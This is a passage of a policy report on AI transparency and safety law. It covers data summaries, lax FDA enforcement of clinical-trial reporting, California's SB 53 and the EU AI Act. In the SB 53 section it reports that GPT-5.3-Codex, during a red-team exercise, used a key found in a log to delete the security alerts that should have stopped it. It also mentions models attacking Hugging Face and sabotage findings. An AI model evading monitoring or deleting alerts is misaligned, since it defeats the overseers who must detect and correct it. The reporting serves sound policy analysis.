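An illustrator cannot learn from either kind of summary whether a company trained on one of her drawings, even if the company completes it carefully. She would need to submit the drawing and get a yes or no. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call this "membership access" and found no current policy that requires it. They call the mismatch between a law's aims and the information it requires a "specification gap", one of three fallacies they see in data transparency policy, along with gaps in enforcement and impact.

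Whitmer and Rashkovich unintentionally illustrate the specification gap in their argument for AB 2013. They mention that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset, but those researchers could look inside the dataset itself. A high-level summary would not have revealed the images.

Fuller summaries could still help some people. If a company named its crawlers, website owners could block them. A large newspaper could use a list of the most heavily scraped domains to decide whether to ask for payment, though the list would rarely include an individual artist's website. Journalists and researchers could compare companies, as the Dublin lab already does. Shen and colleagues think disclosure rules should be designed for such intermediaries, since complete information about training data would overwhelm ordinary consumers.

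These benefits depend on the summaries being true. A model can learn from a book without ever reproducing it, so testing the model cannot show that a company left the book out of its disclosure. Shen and colleagues compare this with food labels, which are much easier to check. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it randomly sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped randomly sampling labels, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading ones.

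Companies also have a financial reason to be vague, because an honest list of sources can become evidence in a copyright case. Suppose the invented company, whose maximum EU fine is $600 million, could face a $1.5 billion settlement like Anthropic's. If a full list raised the chance of that settlement by more than 40 percentage points, omitting sources would cost less on average, even if the company were certain to pay the maximum fine. The California law that the state would probably use to enforce AB 2013 caps the penalty at $2,500 per violation. For a single violation, omitting sources would cost less if a full list raised the chance of the settlement by about two in a million. The state could allege many violations or ask a court to order a better disclosure, but the incentive would remain strong.

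Private lawsuits are unlikely to fill this gap. Shen and colleagues explain that a copyright holder suing under the same California law would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure, not by the training itself. Even then, the court could not award civil penalties, so most copyright holders would do better to sue over the copying.

Disclosure rules can also have unintended effects. After the United States made sesame a labelled allergen, some food producers reported it as an ingredient more often, because they were less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. Similarly, an AI developer can protect itself by saying that its data "may include" every sensitive category on the list, but readers then cannot tell which categories the data contains.

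Even accurate summaries may not give customers much choice. Open Future believes that all the major developers train on more or less the same public material and may be reluctant to admit it. If so, a customer who objects to one company's data would find no better alternative among its main competitors. Open Future thinks the summaries could still be useful, because if they showed that every large model depends on the same public web, governments might pay more attention to how the people who created its content share in the profits.

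## Clinical trial reporting under a law that was rarely enforced

Large AI developers have had to publish training data summaries for little more than a year. A 2007 law similarly requires drug companies and universities in the United States to post the results of certain clinical trials on a public website. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can seek fines against those that do not, but it has never imposed one. Their record is direct evidence of how large organizations behave when the public can check whether they comply but punishment is very unlikely.

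### Which trials must report

Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA) requires those responsible for certain trials to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government registry, and later submit a summary of the results. Without such a requirement, a company can choose to publish only the trials in which its drug worked.

The deadline for reporting results is one year after the "primary completion date", when the last participant makes the final visit for the trial's main outcome. The sponsor, the organization that starts and controls the trial, is usually responsible for reporting. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the sponsor can designate the lead researcher instead.

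For a decade, people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A rule that took effect in January 2017 settled much of this. It covers trials that test an FDA-regulated drug, biological product or medical device and have some connection to the United States. It leaves out phase 1 drug trials (small, early safety studies), feasibility studies of devices, and studies that only observe patients. Sponsors can obtain a certificate that delays the reporting deadline, for example if FDA has not yet approved the product.

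FDA normally begins with a "pre-notice", a letter that gives the recipient 30 days to fix the problem. If the results are still missing, it publishes a formal notice of noncompliance, which allows another 30 days. It considers a fine only after that. The original maximum was $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 for each further day, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020). *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of US academic centres, reports that inflation has since raised the daily amount to $14,724 per study.

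At that rate, a year of daily fines for one trial would total about $5.4 million. But the daily fines start only if a sponsor fails to act within 30 days of a formal notice. A sponsor can therefore miss the deadline by years, wait for the notice, and still post its results before the daily fines begin.

### How many sponsors reported

The first results under the new rule were due in January 2018. Twenty months later, the Oxford researchers DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the whole registry of 316,342 trials and applied the rule's criteria to each one. Their paper, *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), reports 4,209 trials whose results were due. They excluded 666 trials that had certificates of delay and any trial whose registry entry was too incomplete to tell whether its results were due.

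Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of these trials (40.9%) and late for another 964, for a total of 2,686 (63.8%). They had submitted nothing for the remaining 1,523. The median delay was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows. The share of trials that reported on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

DeVito and colleagues compared types of sponsors using odds ratios. The odds of reporting are the number of trials with reported results divided by the number without, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. The ratios below are adjusted for other recorded features, such as the trial's phase and location, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

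| Comparison | Odds ratio for reporting at all | Odds ratio for reporting on time |
|---|---|---|
| Industry sponsors against sponsors outside both industry and the US government | 1.62 (1.35–1.96) | 3.08 (2.52–3.77) |
| Sponsors with the most registered trials against those with the fewest | 17.11 (13.00–22.54) | 11.84 (9.36–14.99) |

An odds ratio of 17 means that large sponsors' reporting rate was less than 17 times that of the smallest sponsors. If the smallest sponsors reported 30% of their trials, their odds of reporting would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 17.11 gives odds of 7.3, or a reporting rate of 88% for large sponsors. The difference between companies and other sponsors was much smaller. With the same starting point of 30%, the industry odds ratio of 1.62 would raise the rate only to 41%.

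A "large" sponsor here is one that has registered many trials. This includes big university hospitals but not a rich company that has run only two trials.

The industry's advantage in reporting came mostly from companies that met their deadlines, but overdue industry trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported. Part of the reason may be that some small firms no longer exist, since FDA (2024) mentions closing cases because the company was defunct. Other companies may have chosen not to report disappointing results.

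### Why large sponsors report more

The simplest explanation is that large sponsors have staff whose job is to watch deadlines. A company with 200 trials needs a system for reporting them, while a doctor who runs one trial in a career may never have heard of the duty to report. Reporting rose steeply just before the deadline, especially in industry, as one would expect if staff were tracking it. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (2026), by the lawyers Wicks and Clissold, likewise attributes most failures to broken processes rather than strategy. This explanation is less flattering to large sponsors than legal caution, because it attributes their better reporting to administration rather than a stronger wish to obey.

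Administrative capacity cannot fully explain the differences in reporting, though. US government agencies have plenty of administrators, yet they reported only 31.4% of their trials on time, the lowest rate of any group. FDA had also sent them no pre-notices by April 2021, according to Pink Sheet's *Clinical Trial Disclosure*.

Drug companies also depend on FDA for permission to sell their products. When they apply, they must certify that they have met the reporting duty, and knowingly submitting a false certificate is itself an offence. A company with a billion-dollar drug under review has good reason to avoid a dispute with the agency over missing results. FDA says that more than 430 inspections of sponsors and researchers between 2017 and October 2023 found few violations. A study summarized in RAPS's *Study* (2026) found that companies had completed the follow-up studies promised at approval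 for nearly nine in ten drugs, and had published the vast majority of the results. But neither figure has a comparison group of sponsors that do not need FDA's approval.

Most of the entries in FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance*, a list that runs to March 2024, are small firms and individual doctors, with only a few large companies such as Novartis and Celgene. This counts against the idea that dependence on FDA is the main reason companies report trial results, since small biotechnology firms may need a single approval to survive and should therefore also report well. However, a small firm whose only drug has failed may no longer need anything from FDA. The registry cannot be used to test this explanation because it keeps confidential whether a trial belongs to an application for a new drug.

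The effect of reputation is even harder to isolate. Well-known companies and universities both have more to lose from a headline about hidden results. According to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), an article by the trial transparency campaign group TranspariMED, deliberate concealment is less of a problem at universities. Academic researchers simply have little career incentive to write up a treatment that did not work.

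The Oxford group adds to the reputational pressure through a public website, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which ranks sponsors by name and lists each overdue trial. Large sponsors could respond more strongly because journalists can compare their percentages with those of rivals, while a small sponsor may appear only once in a long list. But the tracker names every sponsor, and the study did not measure how much attention each one received.

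In the data, a sponsor's size and whether it is a company each matter for reporting after accounting for the other. The data cannot show how much of either effect comes from compliance staff, dependence on the FDA, reputation or tracking, since large drug companies have all of these at once.

AI companies share only some of the traits that may explain why large trial sponsors reported results more promptly than small ones. The largest AI companies are well known and have plenty of lawyers, but none of the laws in the previous sections requires them to get the same regulator's approval for each product they sell. The risk of copyright suits also gives them a reason to disclose little. These differences could explain why the largest AI developers were slower than small ones to publish training summaries.

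### Hundreds of letters and no fines

Researchers led by Reshma Ramachandran at Yale used a freedom of information request to obtain 58 pre-notice letters that FDA sent from 2013 to April 2021, a period in which thousands of trials were out of compliance. FDA sent one batch in 2013 and 2014 and then almost nothing until 2020. Ramachandran said in *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* (Craven, 2021) that there was no "rhyme or reason" to the choice of trials.

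By April 2026 the number of pre-notices had reached 232, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026). That is only about 35 a year since 2021. FDA issued its first formal notice in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, nearly four years after the trial had ended. By July 2026, FDA's web page listed eight notices and no penalties. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (2026) reported that Duchesnay and Addex were sent one notice each in October, which would bring the total to ten.

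DeVito and colleagues counted 2,487 trials in breach by September 2019 and estimated that strict enforcement could already have raised more than $4 billion in fines. Even if all ten notices concerned those trials, the chance of receiving one would have been about 0.4%, and the chance of a fine would have been zero. In Becker's terms, the expected fine was practically nothing, yet sponsors had reported almost two-thirds of their trials.

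FDA gave its reasons in 2024, when it answered a petition from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group that wanted it to send at least 250 pre-notices a year. To impose a fine, the agency must prove the violation, possibly at a hearing before an administrative judge, and the sponsor can then appeal twice. FDA also said that no software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so its staff must check confidential documents by hand. It refused to commit to sending a set number of letters, but agreed to publish the ones it sends.

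The Oxford study shows that outsiders can learn a lot about compliance from public data alone. Sponsors are legally responsible for the accuracy of their registry entries, and DeVito and colleagues argue that a sponsor is in breach even if a trial only looks overdue because its entry is wrong. This responsibility leaves sponsors much less room to decide for themselves whether the law covers them. In New York, by contrast, an employer that posts no bias audit does not have to explain why. Still, the FDA would need stronger evidence to fine a company than researchers need to list it on a website.

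### Did letters or public tracking raise reporting?

FDA's letters seem to work well on the sponsors that receive them. After a pre-notice, the median time to submit the missing results was 22 days. One doctor received a pre-notice in July 2020 and did nothing for 13 months. He submitted his results within a day of FDA's formal notice, according to CU Anschutz's *FDA issues first Notice of Noncompliance to an individual investigator*. The violation will stay on his trial's public record permanently. FDA reported that all recipients of the first five notices had resolved their cases by December 2023.

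Nobody has compared these sponsors with similar ones that received no letter, and some might have reported soon anyway. But many of the trials were years overdue, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence that so many submissions arrived within weeks. The speed also suggests that many recipients already had the results and had neglected to report them, because a company determined to hide a failed trial would probably have held out longer. This is encouraging for the EU's small AI Office, since sending a letter takes far less work than imposing a fine. However, the FDA could see what was missing before it wrote, so letters may not work as well for duties that companies carry out internally.

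The evidence on public tracking is weaker. The Oxford tracker started within weeks of the first deadline under the new rule, so there is no earlier period to compare it with. In its first year and a half, the share of trials reported on time rose briefly and then stayed flat, though naming sponsors may have prevented a decline. UAEM says reporting by universities improved after it published a report on them in 2019 and contacted them. But UAEM was judging its own campaign, and universities were still adapting to the new rule at the time.

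More recent estimates of the share of missing results are lower. In 2026 TranspariMED cited a figure of 21.5% from an independent tracking tool, compared with 36.2% in the Oxford study. FDA (2026) reported 29.6% for trials "highly likely" to fall under the law. King & Spalding points out in *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) that the agency did not disclose which years it had examined. It is therefore hard to say which estimate is more accurate.

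Some of this improvement would have happened even if sponsors had not changed their behaviour. In September 2019, no result under the new rule was more than about 20 months late. By 2026 the oldest had been due for eight years, so slow sponsors had had much more time to catch up. The share reported on time would be a fairer measure of behaviour, but neither of the 2026 figures gives it. Comparisons with the years before 2017 are also unreliable. A 2015 study found that sponsors had reported 13.4% of trials within a year, but it included trials that the law did not cover.

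On 30 March 2026, FDA tried a new approach and emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. This took little work because FDA did not first check whether the law covered each trial. Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, expected the emails to produce hundreds of missing results. Christopher Morten, a law professor who had worked on the UAEM petition, feared they would be "more symbolic than substantive". TranspariMED plans to obtain the list of recipients and count how many have since reported, which would be a better test of mass reminders than anything available so far.

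### What a posted result leaves open

DeVito and colleagues counted a trial as reported if its sponsor had submitted results, without judging their quality. A sponsor that posted an incomplete summary on time would count as fully compliant. However, earlier research they cite found that results on ClinicalTrials.gov were generally of high quality and in many respects more complete than journal articles. The registry requires results in tables, which probably leaves less room for vagueness than California's "high-level summary" of training data.

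Even a complete registry entry only summarizes a trial. FDA warns that readers generally cannot judge whether a product is safe or effective from one trial's entry. FDA receives far more data when a company applies for approval, and could check the public entry against it.

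## California's law on companies' own safety frameworks

California's SB 53 lets each large AI developer write its own safety framework, then requires the developer to follow it. Drug trial sponsors, by contrast, must report results in a format the government chose.

### What the law requires

SB 53 deals only with "catastrophic risk". The statute, which AGORA reproduces, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

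Under the statute, a company above the 10^26-operation threshold is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts toward this total, so a rich company cannot avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary.

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
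| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add their risk assessments | Before or at release |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
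| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe, how it tests for them, and what protections it then applies. It must also cover the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model might evade oversight while the company's own staff use it.

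The law requires developers to report only certain safety incidents. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can be a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

The Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. The clause also has no rule for counting violations, whereas New York City's hiring law counts each day of a violation separately.

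These sums are tiny for the companies. Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, compares the maximum fine with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation and with Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

### Who writes the rules and who checks them

SB 53 prescribes the topics a framework must cover but almost none of its content, so a company that makes stricter promises takes on more legal risk. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every new model before release, and another promises to "consider" outside testing where appropriate. If both release a model without outside testing, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not.

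Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out that a company could lawfully write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can also change its promises if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the law gives no official the power to reject the justification. Read literally, the law would let a company weaken a promise, release a model the next day and publish the change several weeks later.

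California has no routine way to check whether companies keep the promises they make. ARI expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incidents, and the Attorney General must publish a similar summary of reports from employees. Both summaries will be anonymized and aggregated, so the public will not learn which companies they concern.

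### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI reported in the model's system card that the model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one attack, the model set off alerts that should have stopped it. It then found a key in a log file, used the key to get into the system that stored the alerts, deleted them and finished the task. This shows why a developer might want strong safeguards before its own staff use such a model widely, although it is not evidence that the model would turn against OpenAI, because the exercise required it to avoid detection.

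OpenAI's framework called for protections against misalignment when the company deployed a high-risk model internally on a large scale. According to Fortune (2026), these protections are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against them. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these protections, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

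OpenAI replied that the framework did not require the protections for this model. Near the end of the system card, it had written that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model with a high cybersecurity rating needed the protections. It said it had meant to require them only when the rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

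OpenAI's reading is sensible as safety policy, because a model that can break into a computer but loses track of its plan after an hour is much less likely to succeed at sabotaging its developer. But SB 53 binds a company to the framework it published, even if it meant to write a different one. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Gallagher reports that the analysts Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

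Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it is hard to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks on a computer's command line. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work. The system card also contains mixed results from outside testers. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyberattacks, which favours OpenAI. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was better at sabotaging AI research than any Apollo had tested before, although it rarely acted deceptively. Apollo's tasks were short, so they provide little evidence about autonomy over days or weeks.

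OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use would not have met the standard for these protections. It reviewed the model's activity after the fact, so it could not stop harm in progress. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about whether the requirement applied.

If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI might be liable even if it had acted in good faith. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. An honest mistake about the wording could still reduce the fine, since the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

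The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any finding on the allegation by early December. Safety experts brought up the same safeguard again in July, after OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, the Attorney General said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that the state was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws in general. The state sued OpenAI over the attack in November, but the title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance law, not SB 53.

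The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both its promise and a candid account of its monitoring. Outsiders spotted a possible breach of an internal duty within days, which counts in favour of SB 53. But critics would have had much less basis for a complaint if the company had promised less or written a vaguer system card.

### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for difficult reasoning problems. According to Gallagher, the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

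The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations still applied. When the group asked again, Google said that it had also run further evaluations and that these showed the update was safe. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that people had used an unannounced model for seven days.

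The timing suggests that Google's first answer was false, but doesn't prove it. A mode can score much higher on puzzles if it uses more computing power on each answer, even if the underlying model stays the same. But Google's promise covered any material increase in performance, whatever its cause, and a rise from 31.1% to 84.6% seems material. If Google ran new evaluations, it may have kept its promise to test, and the remaining complaint is that nobody outside the company could see the results.

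SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report by the time it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. In 2025, before this rule applied, Google could defend its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro partly because its voluntary commitments set no deadline. A developer that wants to publish later must now argue that its model is neither new nor substantially modified, and the law leaves much of that decision to the developer's own framework.

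### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, years before SB 53. Gallagher describes the policy as a set of conditional promises to apply specified safeguards or pause if a model reached a certain level of ability. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the new legal duty.

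Gallagher calls the compliance framework much thinner than the voluntary policy because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. As a result, California can enforce only the vague promises, since the detailed ones are in the voluntary policy. More charitably, a company that wants to promise more than the law requires, and to revise those promises as it learns, has good reason not to risk a fine each time it falls short. If Anthropic had been able to publish only one document, it might have removed the ambitious parts.

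In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its voluntary safety policy, dropping its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in by making unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments on its own while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

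Karnofsky's explanation also applies to SB 53. When a company both sets a threshold and tests whether its model has crossed it, a strict promise gives the company a reason to conclude that the model has not. OpenAI's judgement about long-range autonomy was open to the same pressure, whether or not it was affected. A legal penalty for breaking the promise strengthens that incentive unless someone else can check the test.

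SB 53 can still apply to the voluntary policy. The law forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, regardless of which document contains the promise. Breaking the voluntary policy would not automatically violate SB 53, but Anthropic might violate it by claiming to follow the policy when it did not. A prosecutor could also argue that the voluntary policy is itself a "frontier AI framework", because the law defines the term broadly as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A court would then have to decide whether a company can choose which of its safety documents is binding.

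### Do this year's Claude models count?

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations to train than SB 53's threshold of 10^26. The law could still cover Anthropic.

SB 53 counts the computing power used for the first training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and learns from its graded results) or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. For example, a developer might use 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If the developer then uses 2 × 10^25 operations to improve this model, the new version has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and is a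 frontier model, even though the update was small.

Kaplan's figure seems to include reinforcement learning, based on a clarification on the social network X that the forum user backslashN (2026) cites in *backslashN's Shortform*. It is less clear whether the figure for each model includes the computing used for its earlier versions, as the law would require.

Anthropic almost certainly remains covered. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, one model above the threshold, and Kaplan wrote only that "most" of the models released this year were below it. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same forum thread, pointed out that the largest ones, such as Claude Fable, may well have exceeded it. Anthropic also wrote a framework to comply with SB 53, so it evidently considers itself covered.

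The figure matters more for individual models, because the framework, the transparency reports and the incident reports all concern "frontier models". If training a Claude model took 8 × 10^25 operations in total, Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report when it released the model, and the law would only encourage it to report a serious incident involving the model. Some of the most capable models of 2026 may therefore have been outside these duties. Anthropic publishes technical reports on its models, but for a model below the threshold this would be voluntary. The law's whistleblower protections do not depend on a model's size. In Europe, where the threshold for the safety duties is 10^25, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would normally be covered.

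Outsiders have had little chance of working out for themselves how much computation a model's training used. Nesov guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times California's threshold, but had to revise the guess after the statement by Anthropic's Kaplan. In 2025, Anthropic contacted the business professor Ethan Mollick about an article he had published and corrected him, saying that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below 10^26 operations, according to a note by Mollick that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog.

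This discretion over scope differs from the kind New York City gives employers. An employer can sincerely argue about how much weight a hiring program has in its decisions, but engineers can calculate the number of training operations from a company's records. The Attorney General could demand those records in a lawsuit, but would have difficulty knowing when to do so, because a model above the threshold looks no different to users from one below it. A company could also plan its training to stay just under the threshold, although there is no sign that Anthropic did so.

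California may soon revise the threshold. The Department of Technology's first review of the law's definitions is due by 1 January 2027, though only the legislature can change them. Kaplan's article discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning. He was writing about limits that companies might adopt to slow AI development, not about SB 53. Loss would track a model's ability more directly than computing power does, but it leaves out any gains from reinforcement learning, and outsiders would still depend on the company for the figure.

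### The case for letting companies write their own rules

The policy writer Dean Ball has defended the open-ended design of SB 53. As Gallagher summarizes his argument, AI is changing too fast for policymakers to determine the best safety standards, so people who understand the technology should take the lead. A detailed statute could require companies to keep running tests that become useless within a year.

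The history of voluntary frameworks partly supports Ball's view. xAI's 50% limit on lying was precise and easy to check, but it probably had little to do with catastrophic risk. If California had written that limit into law in 2025, every developer might now be training its models to meet it. Flexible rules also let companies try different approaches, and publication lets them copy whatever works.

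Gallagher accepts that legislators should probably not write technical standards, but objects to letting companies write the standards they must follow. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that company policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that developers depend on investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns, however sincere a company's managers are.

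Gallagher's alternative comes from accounting in the United States, where an independent non-profit overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards for companies. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI. The government would choose the outcomes, and licensed private organizations would compete to develop technical methods of achieving them. This would answer much of Ball's objection, because specialists could update the methods without waiting for a new law. But no such organizations exist yet for AI, and competing ones might try to attract companies by being lenient.

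ARI also wants minimum standards, independent verification and emergency powers. It notes that SB 53 would not require a company to act even if the company itself found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use. A company that promised in its framework to act would be bound by that promise, but the law doesn't require it to make one. ARI considers SB 53 a good first step for California, but was arguing against using it as the template for a federal law.

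The critics have the stronger case on verification. Ball's argument is about who should decide what a framework contains. It doesn't justify letting a company be the only judge of whether it kept its promises, and independent checks could work even if each company writes its own rules. But checks alone would not be enough. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its legal framework, because it requires so little.

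### OpenAI's proposal and New York's stricter version

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, it called on California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for dangerous behaviour, such as hacking into computers or reading confidential data. OpenAI also wanted stricter cybersecurity rules throughout development.

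These changes would address a gap in SB 53. The law makes a company describe how it handles internal risks, but it sets no minimum for monitoring, and a break-in that injures nobody may not be a reportable incident. Monitoring happens inside the company, though, so the state would again need a way to check whether companies were doing it. OpenAI has since recommended placing safety auditors inside the leading companies, and they could do that checking.

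OpenAI also had commercial reasons to make the proposal. It said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would impose similar costs on its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules could become a "moat" protecting established companies from newer ones, but that they might still be necessary. The effect on small companies would depend on whether California kept the $500 million revenue threshold for the new duties. If it did, the extra costs would fall mainly on OpenAI's largest competitors, which can afford them.

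New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes somewhat further than SB 53. According to Kodama and Chen, it requires more detailed safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, but is otherwise quite similar to California's law. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was more demanding. As ARI describes it, companies would have needed reasonable safeguards and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, so a court could have judged a company's conduct against a standard the company had not written. The final law's requirement for more detail could still make it harder for companies to comply with a vague framework. The shorter deadline may also speed up reporting in California, because a company that has already told New York about an incident has little reason to wait another 12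 days to tell California.

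## The EU's safety rules for the most advanced models

Unlike California, the EU can demand an AI company's internal safety documents and test its models without suing it first. The EU's AI Office, which holds these powers, can also ask the company to take its models off the European market. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) counts these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

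### Four duties

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models with standardized, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from developing, marketing or using the model. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

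The Commission's list of systemic risks is broader than California's definition of a catastrophe. It includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, as well as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). A company must notify the Commission while it is still developing a model with systemic risk, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Releasing the model as open source does not remove the safety duties.

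These duties are mostly internal, and words such as "adequate" leave companies plenty of room for interpretation. But a company could follow its own safety plan exactly and still break EU law if the Commission and then the courts found the plan inadequate. In California, by contrast, a company that promises little and keeps its promise has probably complied.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

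Providers may rely on the Code of Practice to show that they meet the Article 55 duties until the EU has a formal technical standard. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Companies have the same legal duties whether or not they sign the Code. Signing can affect a fine, though, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. The Act does not specify how, but a company that had kept those commitments would surely ask for a reduction.

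Companies that have not signed the Code can also expect more questions, at least in theory. It is hard to tell whether the AI Office treats them differently from signatories in practice, because the Commission has named few of the companies it has questioned. The two it has named most prominently, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed the Code, but the Commission evidently gave more weight to their models' attacks on other organizations during the summer.

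### From a question to a fine

The Act gives the Commission three powers it can use in order of severity, all backed by fines. The AI Office carries out most of this work for the Commission.

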